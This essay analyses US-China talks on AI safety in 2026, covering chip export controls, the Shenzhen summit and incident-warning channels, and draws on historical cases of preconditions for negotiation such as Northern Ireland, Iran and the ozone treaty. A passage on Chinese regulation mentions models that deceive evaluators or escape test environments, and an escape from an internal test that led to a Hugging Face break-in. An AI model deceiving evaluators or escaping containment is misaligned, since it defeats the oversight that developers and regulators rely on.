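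Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the rule took effect on 19 November, the day the presidents met in Shenzhen. The rule also loosened some controls on paper by cancelling the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, including its restrictions on exporting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), but the US government had never enforced the Diffusion Rule.

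For Beijing, the people behind the new rule may have mattered as much as its contents. According to WilmerHale, the bureau announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had ordered and written the rule. Bessent, who runs the Treasury, was also the leading American in the AI talks, so Chinese officials were discussing safety with a man whose department had just helped restrict their companies' computing power. This makes it harder for the Americans to show that the safety talks weren't a means of containment, though it doesn't prove that they were.

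The rule also requires the exporter to keep records of how the data centre checks whether its customers have Chinese owners. Washington may therefore learn more about the computing power that Chinese companies use abroad, while Beijing gets no similar information about American companies. If the two governments discussed limits on training AI models, that information would help the Americans check compliance, but it might strengthen Beijing's objection that the monitoring was one-sided.

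The chip rule did not stop the meetings. Global Times reported that China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed it, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Yet Xi went to the airport to welcome Trump, which he had not done for any other foreign leader since taking power in 2012. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told Bloomberg that Chinese officials blamed the latest restrictions on divisions within the American administration. According to The Straits Times, she thought this gave Beijing an incentive to protect its relationship with Trump. Chip controls may therefore have encouraged Beijing to meet Trump while reducing its trust in any agreement with his government.

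Some Chinese experts see the controls as a reason to change how the two countries compete, not to refuse talks. Li Yan, who directs technology and cybersecurity research at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations in Beijing, argues in *中美AI博弈｜從斷鏈走向智能向善* that uncertainty about where AI is heading is an important reason to talk. Li favours starting with incident notification and joint exercises on extreme risks. But Li also thinks that healthy competition means innovating without cutting off the other side's supply chain, and that practical cooperation depends partly on Washington abandoning its zero-sum view of the contest.

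### What happened in Shenzhen?

The "minimum guardrails" come from Trump's account. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes an agreement to establish them, but in the NBC interview it quotes, Trump said only that both leaders favoured such guardrails, which they had not defined. On the same day, he said he opposed and would not allow strong regulation to control super intelligence. In Global Times' summary of the official Xinhua report, Xi called for more coordination against AI safety risks, but the phrase "minimum guardrails" does not appear.

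Accounts of the military understanding differ in a similar way. Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had also agreed that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". Rediff compared this with Xinhua's account, in which Xi said that AI should remain under human control but did not mention the military. Either Bessent reported a commitment that Xinhua left out, or he interpreted a general remark more specifically. A joint text would have settled the question. A day later, The Straits Times reported that China had published an account of the meeting and the United States had not.

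It is unclear whether the promised November dialogue took place. The Korea Times thought "next exchange" probably referred to the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen, while experts who spoke to VOA expected separate talks during or around the summit. On 24 November, five days after the presidents met, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next dialogue as scheduled for that month. The presidents' conversation included no agreed definition of the guardrails, and if separate talks were still to come, officials had very little time left to meet their deadline.

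Trump and Xi expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). Chips seemed likely to take up much of the preparation. Garcia Herrero said Xi's team would have to "negotiate night and day" before Miami with the friendlier parts of the Trump administration. Time was also short because the trade truce was due to end on 10 January 2027 and a new Congress would take office that month. William Yang, an analyst at the International Crisis Group, expected Democrats to press for stricter chip controls.

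### How ready was each government?

These ratings are for late November 2026. Each of two subjects is rated on the four questions about motivation, optimism, authority and means. The ratings are based on public evidence, which is thin on the Chinese side.

| | US on incident warnings | China on incident warnings | US on binding limits | China on binding limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Fairly strong | Fairly strong | Very weak | Weak |
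| Optimism | Moderate | Moderate, and higher than in August | Weak | Weak |
| Authority at home | Leaders agree, but no named agency | Leaders agree, but no named agency | The president is opposed | Strong over companies, unclear for negotiators |
| Means to deliver | Expert testers, but no complete reporting system | Power to inspect, with possible gaps before release | No testing body that can block a release | Power to inspect, but no permanent outside evaluator |

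Both governments had shown real interest in a channel for incident warnings. The Americans proposed it and the Chinese accepted within a week. Yuyuan Tantian's later post gave a practical reason for wanting one: governments that do not report incidents cannot build up a record of cases or learn how the risks develop. But neither government had visibly sacrificed anything for the channel, such as by giving the other early notice of an embarrassing accident, so their motivation remained untested.

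Their optimism was mostly about modest goals. Chris McGuire thought the modest results of the Washington summit might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow. Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, thought a realistic aim was to start discussing how each country sees the risks and what it can do about them at home.

Both sides were weaker on authority and means. Bessent had Trump's backing, and his department's part in the chip rule suggests that he had influence well beyond finance. But WilmerHale took the unusual wording of the rule's announcement as a sign that agencies had disagreed over whether to issue it. If they also disagree about the incident channel, that might delay a warning. China's He Lifeng could speak for the trade team, but it is unclear whether he could make AI regulators or security agencies share information.

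China's legal powers are considerable but may not cover the incidents that worry people most. The analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* that the binding rules apply when a company offers a generative AI service to the public in mainland China. Regulators can then inspect its training data and algorithms. A separate, non-binding framework lists dangers such as models that deceive their evaluators or escape from test environments. An escape during an internal test of an unreleased model, like the one that led to the Hugging Face break-in, might therefore fall outside the binding rules. The United States also lacked the complete domestic reporting system that Paul Triolo thinks both governments need.

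Trump opposed strong regulation of American AI companies, so he was unlikely to accept binding limits on them in a treaty. If he changed his mind, his administration would need a body with the power to stop a model release or a training run, which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation does not have.

China's position on limits was less definite. The foreign ministry condemned Amodei's call for a slowdown, but officials kept insisting on human control. Li writes that a multilateral framework might cap the intensity of competition or draw red lines, though this shows only that a scholar at a prominent Chinese institute could discuss such limits in public. Beijing probably has more legal power over its companies than Washington has, but a cap could lock in the American lead, and the chip rule gave Chinese officials another reason to suspect that a cap was meant to do that.

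The United States would also have doubts about verifying a binding agreement. Chinese regulators can inspect companies, but according to The Indian Express, Zhao sees nothing in the current rules that lets independent evaluators work inside a lab while it develops a model. Washington would therefore have to trust reports from either the companies or the Chinese government. Beijing would have a similar problem, because American law did not require the embedded evaluators that Amodei proposed.

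### Was the August condition met?

There is little sign that Washington met the condition. The AI passage in the White House fact sheet contains no information about American audit or disclosure rules, and before the summit Trump opposed new restrictions that might slow development. Washington could have given assurances in private, but if Beijing had wanted credit for forcing them, it would have had a strong reason to announce them.

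More likely, the two governments avoided the condition in September. Their first exchange took place during trade talks, and they then agreed to "exchange views", so both steps could be treated as less than "substantive" discussions. Beijing could then attend without admitting that it had given way, and Washington didn't have to prove anything.

Part of the condition then became a subject for the talks. In August, Yuyuan Tantian demanded that all participants draw the line between security threats and competition together. The first subject it proposed for November, a shared classification of risks, would do much the same thing. Gilad Abiri suggested in Caixin that the governments next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. This resembles the August demand about safety and audit rules, except that the two sides would discuss the rules together instead of one side proving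 its compliance first.

It is too early to say that Beijing dropped the condition altogether. A later post omits it but does not withdraw it, and Chinese officials could bring it back if the talks moved towards binding commitments. The subjects proposed for November would have tested this. A discussion that settled which incidents to report, how quickly, and what follows a failure to report would be substantive by any ordinary standard. If Beijing agreed to all that without a change in American rules, it would have dropped the condition in practice.

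The case shows that a public condition need not prevent an exchange three weeks later, but not whether the condition helped or did harm. Without it, the officials might have met earlier or covered more ground. The presidents had agreed on a dialogue in May and had a summit on 24 September, so their officials had a strong reason to meet shortly before the summit, regardless of the condition. Beijing may also never have meant its social media post as a firm demand.

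The case fits Pruitt's idea that parties need less readiness for exploratory contacts than for full negotiation. But it fits equally well with the idea that both leaders wanted a friendly summit and AI gave them something to announce. If the trade truce collapses in January, the governments' behaviour should help show which explanation is right. They should keep naming contacts and testing the line if they want the channel itself, but will probably stop if they wanted it only for the summit.

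## Do conditions set before talks help, or do they harden refusal?

American and Chinese officials still discussed AI three weeks after China set its condition in August 2026. Other conditions have kept opponents from talking for years, and outright refusal to talk is common, at least in wars. Mastro and Siegel (2023), in *Talking to the Enemy*, found that in almost 60 per cent of wars between states since the Second World War, the two sides never held talks. In about half of those wars, both sides refused. Mastro and Siegel treat a state that sets preconditions as closed to talks until its opponent meets them. By that definition, China was closed to substantive talks in September 2026, even as its officials met the Americans in New York.

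### Why do parties set conditions?

Negotiating can harm a party whether or not it leads to an agreement. In *The Negotiation Calculus*, Kaplow argues that parties to civil conflicts refuse to negotiate when they fear losing supporters at home or abroad, when talks would make their opponents look legitimate, when other groups might see talks as a sign of weakness and press their own claims, or when they can't find a reliable partner. His statistical tests support the argument and suggest that some parties would reach an agreement if they could get past these obstacles to talking.

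Kalin and Abduljaber (2020) tested a longer list of such drawbacks in civil conflicts from 1989 to 2008. Military stalemate and rebel control of territory still mattered, as ripeness theory predicts. But the parties also worried about whether the other side was legitimate and reliable, and about seeming too ready to concede.

Setting a condition can make it easier for a government to enter talks. A government that requires rebels to stop shooting before it meets them can tell its supporters that it is not rewarding violence. If the rebel leader gets his fighters to comply, the government also learns that he can carry out what he agrees to. Beijing's August condition could have worked similarly, because China would have entered the talks having already made Washington change something.

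In Mastro and Siegel's model, even a small cost of asking for talks can prevent them. Suppose A and B are fighting over something worth 1 and have equal chances of winning. The war will cost A 0.2. B's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.4, and only B knows it. If B asks for talks, A makes one take-it-or-leave-it offer. When asking is free, B asks if its cost is 0.1 or more, and A offers 0.4. If B's cost is exactly 0.1, it gains nothing by asking, since fighting on is also worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4.

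Suppose that asking for talks lowers B's payoff by 0.02, because A takes it as weakness. The B whose cost is 0.1 would end up with 0.38, so it keeps fighting. A realises that only a weaker B would now ask, and lowers its offer. The lower offer deters the next-strongest B, and so on until no B asks for talks. The result is this extreme partly because only A can make offers, so A gives B the minimum it will accept and keeps the rest of the savings from peace. If both sides can make offers, a small penalty for asking should deter B less.

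In a second version of the model, the danger for B in opening talks is that A may decide to escalate. B will take that risk if escalation would be too great a burden for A, or if B has already shown that it can withstand it. Mastro and Siegel apply this to the Vietnam War. American officials worried early on that a willingness to talk would look weak, and became open to talks once they had greatly increased their bombing and begun a huge troop build-up. A precondition may appeal to a state that hasn't yet shown its strength, because the state can mention talks while leaving its opponent to take the first risk.

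Conditions can also protect a party from bad offers. *Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information and Risk Preference* (Hwang, 2025) models repeated bargaining between a proposer and a second party that can only accept or reject offers. Once the second party accepts a bad offer under threat, the proposer knows that party is weak and never offers it anything better. The second party may do better by announcing a threshold in advance and refusing to consider anything below it, as a trade union might refuse to open wage talks until the employer rules out cuts. But this works only if the proposer is likely to be able to meet the threshold. Otherwise, the two sides go without agreements.

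A party that makes a real sacrifice to meet a condition gives evidence of good faith. Refusal is weaker evidence of bad faith, since a sincere party may also refuse if it would lose more by meeting the condition than it would gain from the talks.

### How does a condition harden refusal?

Preconditions can harden refusal partly because compliance can look like surrender. Leaders may be willing to make a concession as part of a bargain but not when an enemy demands it before talks begin. Their followers will ask what they got in return, and they will have gained only the talks themselves.

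The demand may also settle in advance what the parties were supposed to negotiate, as the 12-day ceiling would have done in the earlier example of release warnings. In Hwang's model, a party that yields once gets worse offers afterwards, so it has reason to resist a large demand before talks begin, even if it would accept the same terms in a final agreement.

A condition can also trap the party that sets it. Once a leader has told the public that talks are unacceptable without some concession, starting them anyway looks like a defeat, and rivals at home will remember the leader's exact words. If the condition was meant to satisfy a nervous ally, the ally may treat it as a promise.

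### Disarmament in Northern Ireland

The IRA declared a ceasefire on 31 August 1994, and republicans expected its political arm, Sinn Féin, to enter substantive talks. The Irish Department of Foreign Affairs' *The Decommissioning Issue and the International Body* (1995) explains that the Irish government had deliberately left the weapons issue until later, hoping that negotiations would create enough momentum to deal with it. In February 1995, a joint group of British and Irish officials took a similar view, concluding that progress on weapons would probably be politically necessary but not making it a precondition for political progress.

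The next month Sir Patrick Mayhew, the British minister responsible for Northern Ireland, set three conditions in a speech in Washington. Sinn Féin and the IRA had to accept progressive disarmament in principle, agree on how it would work, and give up some weapons before Sinn Féin could join all-party talks. He had not warned the Irish or American governments. The third condition, which became known as Washington Three, caused the deadlock.

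Only the IRA could meet the British government's demand that it surrender weapons before talks, and people who knew the IRA well did not think it would. According to The Irish Times' *Security chiefs advised that IRA surrender of weapons was 'unnecessary'*, Ronnie Flanagan, then deputy head of the Northern Ireland police, privately told an Irish official in 1995 that the British government had "foolishly impaled itself on a hook". He worried more about the IRA's ability to make new weapons than about the ones it had hidden. The highest-ranking British soldier in Northern Ireland thought the demand made sense only as a symbol. So the British government was demanding a humiliating gesture that would have done little to disarm the IRA.

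Mayhew defended the precondition by arguing that talks needed unionists as well as republicans. He told the Irish deputy prime minister that negotiations might never begin if unionists thought disarmament would be put off. John Major, the British prime minister, made a similar case to parliament, describing the weapons held by armed groups on both sides as the biggest single obstacle to the confidence that talks required (Irish Department of Foreign Affairs, *Mitchell Report, Statement to Parliament*, 1996). The argument was serious because unionists could also refuse to come.

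The two governments asked a panel under George Mitchell, a former US senator, to look for a way to resolve the deadlock. The panel, formally the International Body on Arms Decommissioning (1996), concluded that no armed group would give up weapons before all-party talks. Many of the people who told it this wanted the groups to disarm first but did not believe they would. The panel also heard the complaint that Britain had not seriously pursued the demand for prior disarmament until months after the ceasefires, and that pursuing it earlier would have prevented them.

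One side wanted some disarmament before the talks, and the other wanted none until after a settlement. Mitchell's panel suggested that the parties consider some disarmament during the talks, under an independent commission. The panel said disarmament should be mutual and should not require any party to appear to surrender. To reassure unionists, it proposed that everyone in the talks commit to six principles, including peaceful methods, eventual total disarmament, and no use or threat of force to influence the negotiations.

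Melaugh writes in *Brief Note on Decommissioning* that the British government appeared to reject this and chose instead to hold an election to a Northern Ireland forum. On 9 February 1996, about two weeks after the panel's report, the IRA ended its ceasefire with a bomb in London that killed two people. Talks opened that June without Sinn Féin. The deadlock lasted until Labour won the British election of May 1997. The IRA renewed its ceasefire in July, and Sinn Féin signed the six principles and joined the talks on 9 September, two and a half years after Mayhew's speech. The parties reached the Good Friday Agreement seven months later.

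Mayhew's fear about the unionists proved partly right. The hardline Democratic Unionist Party walked out in 1997, but the larger Ulster Unionist Party stayed and signed the agreement. Putting off disarmament also caused problems. The agreement set a two-year target for the armed groups to disarm, but Melaugh records that the IRA did not begin until October 2001 or finish until September 2005. The dispute helped delay Northern Ireland's new government until December 1999, and the British government later suspended it several times. Dropping Washington Three brought everyone needed for an agreement into the talks, but the parties then had to argue about the weapons for years while trying to govern together.

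### Iran's centrifuges

Iran had already agreed once to stop enriching uranium, from 2003 to 2005, while it negotiated with Britain, France and Germany (Arms Control Association, 2013). Those talks stalled and Iran resumed enrichment. The nuclear analysts Albright and Stricker write that in 2005 Iran offered the Europeans an initial cap of 3,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, but insisted on being able to add more later.

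On 31 May 2006, US Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice said that the United States would join the European talks with Iran as soon as Iran fully and verifiably suspended enrichment. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Offers Iran Direct Talks* called this offer a significant shift in American policy, since the United States had previously stayed out of the talks. But Iran's government rejected the offer as "propaganda", as Democracy Now! reported, and its foreign minister said Iran would talk to the Americans but would not give up enrichment.

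Iran could have met the condition quickly, since it only had to switch off its centrifuges, but it objected to what a suspension would mean. In *Press Statement by Director General Mohamed ElBaradei on U.S. Proposal to Join* (2006), ElBaradei, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), described suspension as a way to build confidence. But according to the Arms Control Association, the Bush administration held that Iran should not operate even one centrifuge. An Iranian leader could reasonably conclude that if Iran switched off its centrifuges to join the talks, the Americans would use the talks to try to keep them off.

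Meanwhile, Iran kept building centrifuges.

| Date | Number of centrifuges |
|---|---|
| October 2006 | 328 installed at the pilot plant at Natanz |
| November 2013 | 15,420 first-generation machines installed at Natanz, of which 8,840 were operating |
| Early 2014 | About 19,000 installed at Natanz and Fordow together |
| Limits agreed in 2015 | 5,060 at Natanz and 1,044 at Fordow |

The 2006 figure is the weakest of the four because it comes from a partisan opinion piece in The Jewish Press (2013), although the piece cites the IAEA. The Bipartisan Policy Center gives the numbers for November 2013, USIP's *Centrifuges* gives the total for early 2014, and the research organisation NTI gives the limits. Even if the 2006 figure were several times too low, the increase would still be very large.

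The United States relaxed its condition before Iran met it. An American diplomat attended a meeting with the Iranians in Geneva in July 2008, and the Obama administration joined the talks fully in 2009, while Iran was still enriching uranium. The first agreement came only in November 2013, when Iran accepted interim limits in return for some sanctions relief. The final agreement of 2015 left Iran with 6,104 installed centrifuges, about a third of what it had before but more than the 3,000 it had proposed as an initial cap ten years earlier. The two numbers are not directly comparable, because Iran had wanted to expand beyond that initial cap, and the 2015 agreement also set long-term limits and allowed closer inspection. The United States withdrew from the agreement in 2018.

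The condition may not account for all 15,000 extra machines, since Iran might have built many of them during talks as well. However, the number of first-generation machines at Natanz was still 15,420 in May 2015, a year and a half after the interim agreement. The agreement cannot be the only reason growth stopped, because Iran added only four machines between August and November 2013, shortly before it was reached.

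### Two sets of conditions in South Africa

Both sides in South Africa set conditions, with different results. In January 1985 President P. W. Botha offered to release Nelson Mandela if he unconditionally rejected violence as a political instrument. Mandela refused in a statement that his daughter read to a crowd in Soweto, saying that only free men could negotiate and that prisoners could not enter into contracts. He could have renounced violence himself, but he could not have committed the ANC to doing the same from his cell. He would also have given up the ANC's armed campaign, one of its main sources of pressure, and gained nothing for the movement in return.

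In August 1989, a committee of the Organisation of African Unity adopted the Harare Declaration, which Pruitt says ANC leaders had written. To create a climate for negotiation, the government had to release political prisoners, lift the bans on political organisations, take its troops out of the townships, end the state of emergency, and stop political trials and executions. The ANC would not disarm or stop fighting first, but once the government had met these conditions, the two sides would discuss a mutual ceasefire.

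Only the government could meet these conditions, and it could meet most of them by decree. On 2 February 1990 the new president, F. W. de Klerk, lifted the bans on the ANC and other movements, and nine days later he released Mandela. Secret contacts had already made each side more hopeful about the other. In early May, less than nine months after the declaration, the government and the ANC held their first formal talks.

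The government had not yet met all the conditions, since the state of emergency was still in force and many political prisoners were still in jail. The government and the ANC dealt with the remaining conditions in two short joint documents. In the Groote Schuur Minute of May 1990, they committed themselves to peaceful negotiation and set up a working group on the release of prisoners, and the government agreed to work towards lifting the emergency. In the Pretoria Minute of August, the ANC suspended its armed actions immediately, and the government accepted a timetable for releases. The ANC thus gave de Klerk much of what Botha had demanded in 1985, but only as a suspension and in return for government commitments.

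South Africa's formal constitutional talks began in December 1991. They broke down the following year, and thousands of people died in political violence before the first election open to all races in April 1994. The conditions helped the two sides start negotiating, but did not prevent the breakdown or the violence.

### A treaty without a mandate

In 1993 the UN General Assembly called for a treaty to ban the production of fissile material, the plutonium and highly enriched uranium used in nuclear weapons. The work went to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which now has 65 members. The Conference must agree on a mandate before it can negotiate, and it decides everything by consensus, so any member can prevent talks from starting. No state demanded this of the others, but the rule has had the same effect as a precondition that only all 65 members together can satisfy.

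The members disagreed about whether the treaty should cover only future production or also the stocks that states already held. In March 1995 a Canadian ambassador, Gerald Shannon, proposed a mandate that left the question open and allowed any delegation to raise it during the negotiations. This seemed to solve the problem, but the members still could not start negotiating, partly because some wanted parallel work on nuclear disarmament.

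A committee finally met for a few weeks in 1998, after India and Pakistan had tested nuclear weapons. Its mandate ended with that year's session, and the conference did not renew it. Other disputes then hindered progress, including one over China and Russia's demand for work on weapons in space. In May 2009 the conference agreed on a programme that included negotiations on the treaty, but Pakistan blocked the procedural decisions needed to carry it out. Pakistan argued that a ban on future production alone would lock in India's advantage in existing material. Expert groups under the General Assembly later studied the treaty, but they had no power to negotiate it.

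India and Pakistan kept producing fissile material in the meantime, which gave each a larger stock to protect. More than thirty years after Shannon's report, the conference had held no sustained negotiation and there was no treaty.

Pakistan could have blocked the treaty even after talks began, because the conference would also have needed consensus to adopt a text. Its refusal to start makes more sense if negotiating had disadvantages of its own, as Kaplow argues it does in civil conflicts. Once negotiations were under way, Pakistan might have had to reject a nearly finished treaty that almost everyone else wanted, which would have drawn more attention than a procedural objection at the start.

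### What separates a helpful condition from a harmful one?

The four cases contain six conditions, because the parties in Northern Ireland and South Africa each tried more than one. Five features help explain why some conditions worked better than others. The "prize" in the last column is whatever the talks are supposed to settle.

| Condition | Reversible? | Reciprocal? | Observable? | Within the party's power? | Distinct from the prize? |
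|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Ireland: give up some weapons first | No, though the IRA could replace them | No | Yes | Doubtful | Partly |
| Northern Ireland: ceasefire and six principles | Yes | The principles were | Mostly | Yes | Yes |
| Iran: suspend enrichment | Yes | Hardly | Yes | Yes | No |
| South Africa, 1985: Mandela renounces violence | With difficulty | No | Only as words | No, he could not commit the ANC | No |
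| South Africa, 1989: free prisoners and lift bans | In law, but at a high political cost | Later, through the ceasefire | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
| Fissile material: consensus on a mandate | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, each state needs all the others | Partly |

Reversibility matters because a party does not know whether the talks will succeed. Suppose success would be worth 10 to the party, the chance of success is one half, and the condition requires a concession worth 6. If the party can never take the concession back, complying is worth 0.5 × 10 − 6 = −1, and it refuses. If it can take the concession back when the talks fail, and loses only 1 from having made it, complying is worth 0.5 × (10 − 6) − 0.5 × 1 = 1.5, and it agrees.

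A reversible condition is easier for an insincere party to meet, because it can back out later. Unionists had good reason to doubt a ceasefire, because the IRA had ended one in 1996. Whoever sets such a condition therefore has to keep checking that the other side is complying. This is easier if the condition is observable, as in Iran, where IAEA inspectors could see whether the centrifuges were spinning.

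Complying with a condition looks less like surrender when every side must comply. Sinn Féin could sign Mitchell's principles because everyone at the talks had to accept them, including the unionists. Botha's condition bound only one side. However, a reciprocal condition can still do harm. Every member of the Conference on Disarmament has the same veto, so no member can meet the condition of consensus on its own.

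A party's ability to meet a condition depends on its internal politics as well as its resources. The IRA had weapons it could hand over, but its leaders might not have been able to do so without splitting the movement. According to The Irish Times, the IRA believed the British had handled matters in a way designed to cause such a split. Anyone setting a condition should therefore ask what would happen to a leader who complied.

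The Iranian case suggests that the last feature matters a great deal. Iran could have suspended enrichment quickly, reversibly and in full view of inspectors, but it refused because enrichment was what the dispute was about. The Harare conditions were easier for de Klerk to accept because he could free prisoners and legalise the ANC without first conceding majority rule. Legalising the ANC did make it much harder to keep power from the majority, but the constitution was still open to negotiation.

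China's August condition does poorly by these standards. It was too vague for anyone to tell whether Washington had complied. Trump opposed strict rules, and Congress might not have passed them even if he had changed his mind. Rules for AI developers were also likely to be a large part of any substantive talks. A better condition for talks on incident warnings would be for each government to name an office and a person to receive the warnings. Each could do this alone and without promising to report anything, and the other could check it with a phone call.

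### Did the conditions cause the delays?

The reasons for setting conditions may also affect how the talks turn out. A government that distrusts its opponent may demand disarmament first, while a more trusting one may ask only for a friendly letter. If talks fail more often after heavy conditions, distrust might have caused both the conditions and the failures.

Suppose that 60 out of 100 conflicts are fairly easy to settle and 40 are hard. The parties reach agreement in 80 per cent of the easy conflicts and 20 per cent of the hard ones, whatever conditions they set. But they mostly set light conditions in easy conflicts and heavy ones in hard conflicts.

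| | Light conditions | Heavy conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Easy conflicts | 50, with 40 agreements | 10, with 8 agreements |
| Hard conflicts | 10, with 2 agreements | 30, with 6 agreements |
| All conflicts | 42 agreements out of 60 (70%) | 14 agreements out of 40 (35%) |

In the table, heavy conditions make no difference to the chance of agreement when easy conflicts are compared with easy ones and hard with hard, though the bottom row alone suggests that they halve it. Nobody can sort real conflicts this neatly, because how hard a conflict was often becomes clear only once it is over.

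South Africa may be an easy case in this sense. According to Zartman and de Soto, de Klerk had seen by 1990 that his government's failures at home and abroad were doing it more and more damage. It might have freed the prisoners even without the Harare Declaration. The declaration may have helped only by making clear what the ANC would regard as enough.

The cases people remember may also create the opposite bias, making conditions look worse than they are. A condition that blocks talks for years becomes famous, while historians have little to write about when a party meets a modest condition within a week. Waiting can also have benefits that are hard to see. The War Prevention Initiative notes in its digest on Kerry's failed Israeli-Palestinian talks that bringing parties together too soon can be counterproductive.

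Statistical methods can reduce the problem. *Outside the Battlefield* uses data on negotiations in internal conflicts from 1980 to 2005 to estimate jointly whether the parties were willing to negotiate and whether those who negotiated settled. War-weariness made parties more willing to negotiate, while agreement within each side created the opportunity for a settlement. A study that looked only at conflicts with talks could miss this, because the parties that negotiated were not typical. The same method could help with studying preconditions, but researchers would first have to record how demanding each condition was.

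Another approach is to compare the same parties before and after a condition changes. In Northern Ireland, Sinn Féin joined the talks about four months after a new British government took office and dropped the demand for prior disarmament. This suggests the demand had kept it out, but the new government also had a large majority, whereas Major's had sometimes needed unionist votes in parliament. In Iran's case, the United States dropped its condition in 2009, but an agreement took another four years. By 2013 Iran had a new president and was under much heavier sanctions, so the condition was at most one of several obstacles.

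The best evidence that a condition did harm comes from people who predicted it. In November 1995 Flanagan told an Irish official that the armed groups would never hand over even a few weapons before talks, and he expected the IRA to resume some violence in Britain. A month later, eight weeks before the London bomb, the Irish Department of Foreign Affairs recorded Dublin's view that insisting on prior disarmament would have made talks impossible and might have unravelled the peace.

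## What happens when talks begin before the main parties are ready?

The Irish government had wanted to start talks first and rely on their momentum to resolve the weapons issue. Governments have taken the same approach elsewhere, starting negotiations while a state or industry that the agreement needed was still unwilling.

| Subject | Talks opened | Who was not ready | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
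| Ozone layer | A convention without controls in March 1985, then talks on controls from December 1986 | The European Community and the chemical industry | Montreal Protocol, September 1987 |
| Troops in Central Europe | October 1973 | The Soviet Union and, in part, the United States | No treaty by February 1989, but new talks produced one in November 1990 |
| Checks on biological weapons | January 1995 | The United States, among others | The United States rejected the draft in July 2001 |
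| Autonomous weapons | May 2014 | The United States and Russia | Two more years of work, agreed in November 2026 |

An eventual agreement doesn't prove that the early talks helped, because something outside the talks may have changed the reluctant party's mind.

### Ozone: from a framework to controls

In the 1970s, the chemists Frank Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina worked out that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, foam and spray cans, could damage the ozone layer. *This Day in History* records that 20 nations signed the Vienna Convention on protecting the ozone layer in 1985. The convention arranged cooperation on research but set no limits on CFCs.

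The negotiators had failed to agree on limits. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries proposed a ban on CFCs in most spray cans, which they had largely adopted already. The European Community proposed a cap on production capacity, and its factories had capacity to spare. Each side wanted a rule that would mainly burden the other. The negotiators postponed the controls, but agreed to hold technical workshops and to resume negotiations, aiming to finish in 1987. Two months later, British scientists reported a large loss of ozone over Antarctica.

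Formal negotiations began in Geneva in December 1986. On 16 September 1987, 24 states signed the Montreal Protocol, according to *Ozone Diplomacy*, a 2019 essay in a college anthology. They agreed to freeze and then reduce their production and consumption of the main CFCs, as Militello describes in *The Battle of Montreal* (2019). They aimed to halve both by the end of the 1990s.

Some of the progress between 1985 and 1987 was technical. At the third negotiating session, in April 1987, Peter Usher of the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) reported on a meeting at which scientists had compared their computer models. According to UNEP's record, the models predicted similar ozone losses for any given set of controls. The delegates could therefore use one representative model to examine every proposal, and governments could no longer pick the model that suited their position.

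The models were incomplete and had not predicted the ozone loss over Antarctica. Scientists did not establish that CFCs had caused it until after the negotiations ended. Delegates could still use the models to compare proposals. They also worded the protocol to cover activities "likely to modify" the ozone layer, so that they could act before the science was certain and adjust the rules later. For AI, a tool comparable to those models would be a test that American and Chinese evaluators could each run on the same model with the same result.

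In the ozone talks, personal trust grew mainly at two workshops in 1986, in Italy and Virginia, where experts discussed the evidence and possible controls without having to defend national positions. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later credited these workshops with much of the goodwill in the formal sessions. The talks also had officials whose job was to find a deal. One was Mostafa Tolba, head of the UN Environment Programme, who invited the heads of the most important delegations to small private meetings in 1987, where they could work on a draft that none of their governments had proposed.

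### Why did DuPont change its position?

Governments also became more ready for talks because their chemical companies did. In *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (2005), Falkner writes that leading firms such as DuPont in the United States and ICI in Britain were important in shaping governments' negotiating positions. DuPont alone made 20 to 25 per cent of the world's CFCs, according to Montague's newsletter *DuPont Now Favors Controls on Chemicals Harming Earth's Ozone*.

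DuPont had not always wanted controls. Greenpeace, a critic of the company, says DuPont suspended its research on substitutes once Ronald Reagan took office in 1981, because it no longer expected political pressure. But in 1986 DuPont issued a statement in favour of a protocol to limit CFC emissions worldwide. It also wanted CFC users and producers, environmental groups and federal agencies to agree on a position that could guide American diplomats.

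A spokesman attributed the change to new findings that CFCs destroy ozone and the discovery that ozone over the South Pole dropped by 40 per cent each winter. In *There's Money in the Air* (1997), Maxwell and Briscoe put more weight on DuPont's commercial interests. CFCs were becoming less profitable, and international limits would create a market for substitutes that only DuPont and a few other producers could supply. The US Environmental Protection Agency was also under a legal deadline to decide on new controls in 1987. American rules alone would have hurt DuPont but not its foreign competitors, while a protocol would bind them too.

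DuPont's later actions suggest that both explanations are partly right. In 1987 its representatives told Congress that ozone depletion was not an imminent crisis, according to the Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol*. Commercial interest explains that testimony more easily than a change of mind about the science. In early March 1988 its chairman still told senators that the evidence did not call for dramatic cuts. Later that month a panel of scientists reported ozone losses over populated northern regions, and DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. The company had been ready for modest international limits well before it was ready for a phase-out.

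The reluctant parties were motivated mainly by the Antarctic discovery, the threat of American regulation and the prospect of selling substitutes, and only a little by the early talks. But governments had already arranged the workshops and a timetable when those reasons appeared. The Vienna Convention had taken them about three years to write, so they probably would not have finished by September 1987 if they had started from nothing in 1986. The early talks therefore sped up the negotiations and gave the parties some of the optimism that Pruitt considers necessary.

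### What else can a party gain from talks?

Most of the ozone negotiators wanted an agreement, though they disagreed about its terms. Governments also go to talks for other reasons. In *How Nations Negotiate* (1964), the American strategist Fred Iklé used the term "side effects" for the consequences of talks that have nothing to do with reaching an agreement. A party may want to keep in contact, collect intelligence, spread propaganda, deceive its opponent or impress a third country. Some of these aims are harmless or even useful. Zartman thinks that talks held for side effects can turn into talks about a settlement, but that the parties may first have to see the moment as ripe.

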